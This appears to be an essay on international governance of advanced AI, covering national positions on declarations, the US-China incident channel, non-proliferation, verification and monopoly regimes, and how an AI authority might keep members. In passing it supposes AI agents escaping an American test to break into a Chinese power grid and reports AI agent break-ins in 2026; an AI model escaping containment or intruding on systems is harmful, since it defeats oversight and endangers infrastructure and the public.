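| Country | September call, at launch | Paris Declaration | Pax Silica declaration |
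|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No | Expected |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |

The United States has consistently opposed international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said that it had "some bad elements"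 and needed watching, but he has so far left that monitoring to voluntary commitments by American companies.

China's documents are more favourable to an international body, on certain terms. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussing one within the UN. It also says that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers, clearly a reference to American chip controls. In 2025 China published an action plan that encourages open-source development, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. On paper, China is therefore closer than the United States to the September call, although China didn't sign it. But an authority that denied chips to some countries, or banned the publication of some model weights, would conflict with parts of these documents.

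### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference between them is that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where China writes "AI".

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would have to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a similar case. It also quotes an investor who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. A channel requires little harmonisation beyond those two details.

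The American and Soviet navies managed their rivalry at sea with a few shared rules and a way to communicate. In 1972 they agreed on signals between ships, banned simulated attacks on each other's vessels, and arranged to review incidents every year. The agreement held even when relations worsened, because both navies wanted to avoid collisions. But a communication channel only helps if both sides use it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American jets shot down a Chinese balloon.

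Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. At the meeting on 19 November, President Xi Jinping called for more coordination against AI safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement included this, and its account of the outcome doesn't mention the incident channel or shared testing. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. An oral understanding about weapons may be useful, but it doesn't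 oblige either country to change its laws on training or release.

Britain will make the next attempt at a global AI agreement. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker one during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and has offered the help of the British AI Security Institute. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gives the year as 2027. The G20 has an advantage over the September and Paris groups because the United States, China and India all belong to it, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has said that countries may take different approaches to monitoring models. They could do so and still accept one another's tests as equivalent, so common testing methods look like a realistic aim for the G20, but an identical ban on publishing weights does not.

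### Three regimes for rivals

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares three ways for countries to govern a technology with military uses. The first is non-proliferation combined with norms on use, in which countries that have the technology keep it from spreading. The second is a set of restrictions on development and use, backed by verification. The third is an international monopoly. The table gives inferences about what each would require of American and Chinese law.

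| Regime | Law the two rivals would have to share | Law they could keep different |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | One list of chips and weights to withhold, and a ban on publishing those weights | Limits on their own training |
| Verification | Counting rules, training limits and inspectors' right of entry, including at military sites | Licensing procedures and penalties |
| International monopoly | A ban on frontier training outside the common body, and rules for running it | Most rules on how people use AI |

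Emery-Xu and colleagues find a strong historical precedent only for non-proliferation. Nuclear non-proliferation shows how far rivals can agree on common rules when neither has to disarm. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London and agreed on a common list of exports that required safeguards. France took part, although it did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. But the list covered materials and equipment, which have to be physically shipped. For AI, China and the United States would have to treat publishing certain model weights as an export to the whole world and forbid it, which would mean restricting companies that now publish freely.

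Verification would address more risks, but Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that all its difficulties have technical solutions. They also find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, could still rely on nuclear weapons when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological programme anyway, and the convention had no inspectors to detect this. It is unclear what an army could use in place of advanced AI.

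An AI monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, perhaps because inspectors would only have to find large training runs, not judge their purpose. But countries could lose sovereignty. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was operating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. An AI monopoly would also raise the question of who gives up what first. The problem would be worse for AI because a country that handed over its chips would still have its researchers and could have kept copies of its models.

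Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too soon to say which of the three regimes is most feasible. Non-proliferation requires the least change to rivals' laws, but it leaves the rivals free to race each other.

### Whether rivals have a reason to agree

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that no major power has an incentive to agree to international control. A simple condition, which is an illustration and not his own model, helps to show when he would be right. Suppose that both powers have accepted a limit on training. One of them will keep to it out of self-interest if

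p × L > A

where p is the added chance of a disaster if it breaks the limit, L is what that disaster would cost it, and A is the advantage it would gain over its rival. With L = 100, A = 10 and p = 5 per cent, the expected loss is only 5, so the country is better off breaking the limit. It would sign only if it expected to cheat, or if the other side could detect cheating and punish it.

Chatham House argues that a crisis could change this. In terms of the condition, a serious accident might persuade governments that p is 15 per cent, which brings the expected loss to 15 and makes the limit worth keeping. Something like this happened after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within ten months the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

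However, both went on building weapons, and France and China stayed out of the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere. A crisis can also increase A. If Americans believed that China had caused an AI attack, they might value a military lead at 20 instead of 10, and the limit would again fail. The break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026 were a mild test of the crisis argument. They helped to produce the September call, and the incident channel followed within days, but neither the call nor the channel limits what anyone may train or publish.

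Leicht's argument applies most strongly to a compute cap, since a cap directly restricts what each military could build. It is weaker for an incident channel, because neither side gains much from being unable to call the other. It may also be weaker for a narrow ban on publishing weights, because a government that wants a military advantage from a model has good reason to keep it from its rival and from terrorist groups. China's companies do gain customers and influence by publishing, so China would lose something under a ban. But it would lose much less than under a cap if the ban covered only models that substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction.

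Some people would rather not wait for rivals to agree. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-liberties group, objected to the September call, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He says a global agreement would take years, while Europe and the United States could already use existing law to punish careless companies and their bosses. Enforcing existing law could soon make American and European developers more careful, but it would have little effect on a Chinese developer with no business in either place. About 400 scientists have asked for a body with the narrower task of overseeing containment standards and incident reports for models that can hack, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

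### Starting with some countries

If a major power refuses to join, members can try to make membership more attractive than staying out. The Montreal Protocol did this for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members agreed in 1987 to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and in 1990 they created a fund to help poorer members switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every UN member did. The trade restriction alone would probably have achieved less, since China and India could make the chemicals themselves.

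Access to chips could serve the same purpose for countries that must import them, as in Belfield's plan to supply only those with adequate AI rules. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the September call and the Pax Silica declaration, so they seem to want international oversight as well as secure access to chips. Threatening to withhold chips would work less well on China, because the United States already restricts its supply. Members would have to offer China more chips than it gets now, but American policy was moving away from that in the week of the Shenzhen summit. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. An offer of old chips would give China little reason to accept inspections.

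Threatening to withdraw access also worries allies. When the American order in June led Anthropic to switch off two models, the French president called the move "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that Europeans had no say in it. A country that fears losing access again may download Chinese weights as a backup. Access would be a more credible inducement if the authority, rather than any single supplier, decided when to withdraw it.

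Rules can also spread without an offer or a threat. The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect and gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction must have a large market, skilled regulators and strict rules. It must also regulate something that cannot easily move away, and companies must find it impractical to make separate versions for different markets. Similarly, Montenegro uses the euro without belonging to the EU and has no vote on interest rates.

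The last condition often fails for AI. In 2024 Meta published Llama 3.2, a family of open-weight models, under a licence that withheld the versions that handle images from people and companies based in the EU. A developer can therefore avoid European rules by giving up European users, at least on paper, while the weights circulate everywhere else. European testing methods may still spread, because a company that has tested a model for EU regulators can show the same results to South Korean ones. Shared methods make it easier to treat two countries' rules as equivalent, but they don't help enforce a ban on publishing a model.

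A third possibility is two blocs, one around the United States and one around China, with different laws but a few shared arrangements. Each bloc could have its own authority, licences and compute rules. The shared arrangements might be the incident channel, a common definition of a serious incident, and an identical ban on publishing the few most dangerous kinds of model weights.

The layer would need that ban because borders do little to stop open weights. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority blocked the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, over its handling of personal data. By then the weights of R1, DeepSeek's newest model, were public, and Microsoft had put R1 on its cloud service. Blocking the chatbot could keep Italians' data off DeepSeek's servers, but it could not have stopped people in Italy from getting dangerous knowledge from the model, had it contained any.

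None of these arrangements would therefore stop the release of a capable open-weight model from a non-member country, unless that country agreed to the ban. But members could still gain time. If open models from outside trailed the best hosted ones by nine months (an invented figure), the authority could study its members' models to see what capabilities were coming, and use those months to repair vulnerable software or prepare vaccines. That time makes a partial authority worth having, even though it would not give members control over outside models.

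### How Europe kept its members

The European Union kept reluctant countries in by letting them opt out of some projects, funding poorer regions and, since 2009, giving every member a legal way to leave. An AI authority could copy parts of all three.

Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in June 1992, with 50.7 per cent against. Other governments then confirmed that Denmark could keep its currency and stay out of some other policies, and Danish voters approved the treaty in a second referendum in 1993. The exemption worked because Danish monetary policy mostly affects Denmark. An AI authority could likewise let a member opt out of a shared research programme or of rules on hosted services. It could not offer an opt-out from the ban on publishing dangerous weights, because that ban allows no exceptions.

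The second means was money. Maastricht created a Cohesion Fund for members with income per person below 90 per cent of the average, which then meant Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain. The fund helped pay for transport and environmental projects while these countries cut their deficits to qualify for the euro. Proposals to share AI's benefits have a similar purpose. The September call warns against widening the gap in access to AI and says every region should have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.

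An authority could give poorer members computing time, free use of hosted models, and trained testers. It should avoid giving them model weights or chips, which it could not easily take back if a country broke the rules. Computing time and hosted access can be cut off within a day, although countries that remember June 2026 would want a guarantee that this could happen only by a joint decision. These benefits might persuade Kenya or Moldova to join, but are unlikely to persuade the United States or China, which already have advanced models and would be expected to pay for much of the scheme.

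The EU's exit process would be the hardest part of its system for an AI authority to copy. Under Article 50 of the EU treaty, a country normally has two years from giving notice to negotiate its departure. Britain gave notice in March 2017, extended the period and left in January 2020. Its departure was costly and bitter, but it did not give Britain a new weapon against its former partners. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closer precedent, because a country that leaves it could gain such a weapon. The treaty requires only three months' notice, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in January 2003, tested a nuclear device in 2006.

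A country that left an AI authority could use 100,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, to pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A two-year notice period would be better than three months, but only if inspections and training limits applied until the last day. The founding agreement should also require a departing country to return what it received on condition of membership, and not to publish any weights that the authority had banned. Small countries might comply to keep their access to chips and markets. Nobody could force the United States or China to comply, and neither would face anything like the bank run that helped to keep Greece in the euro.
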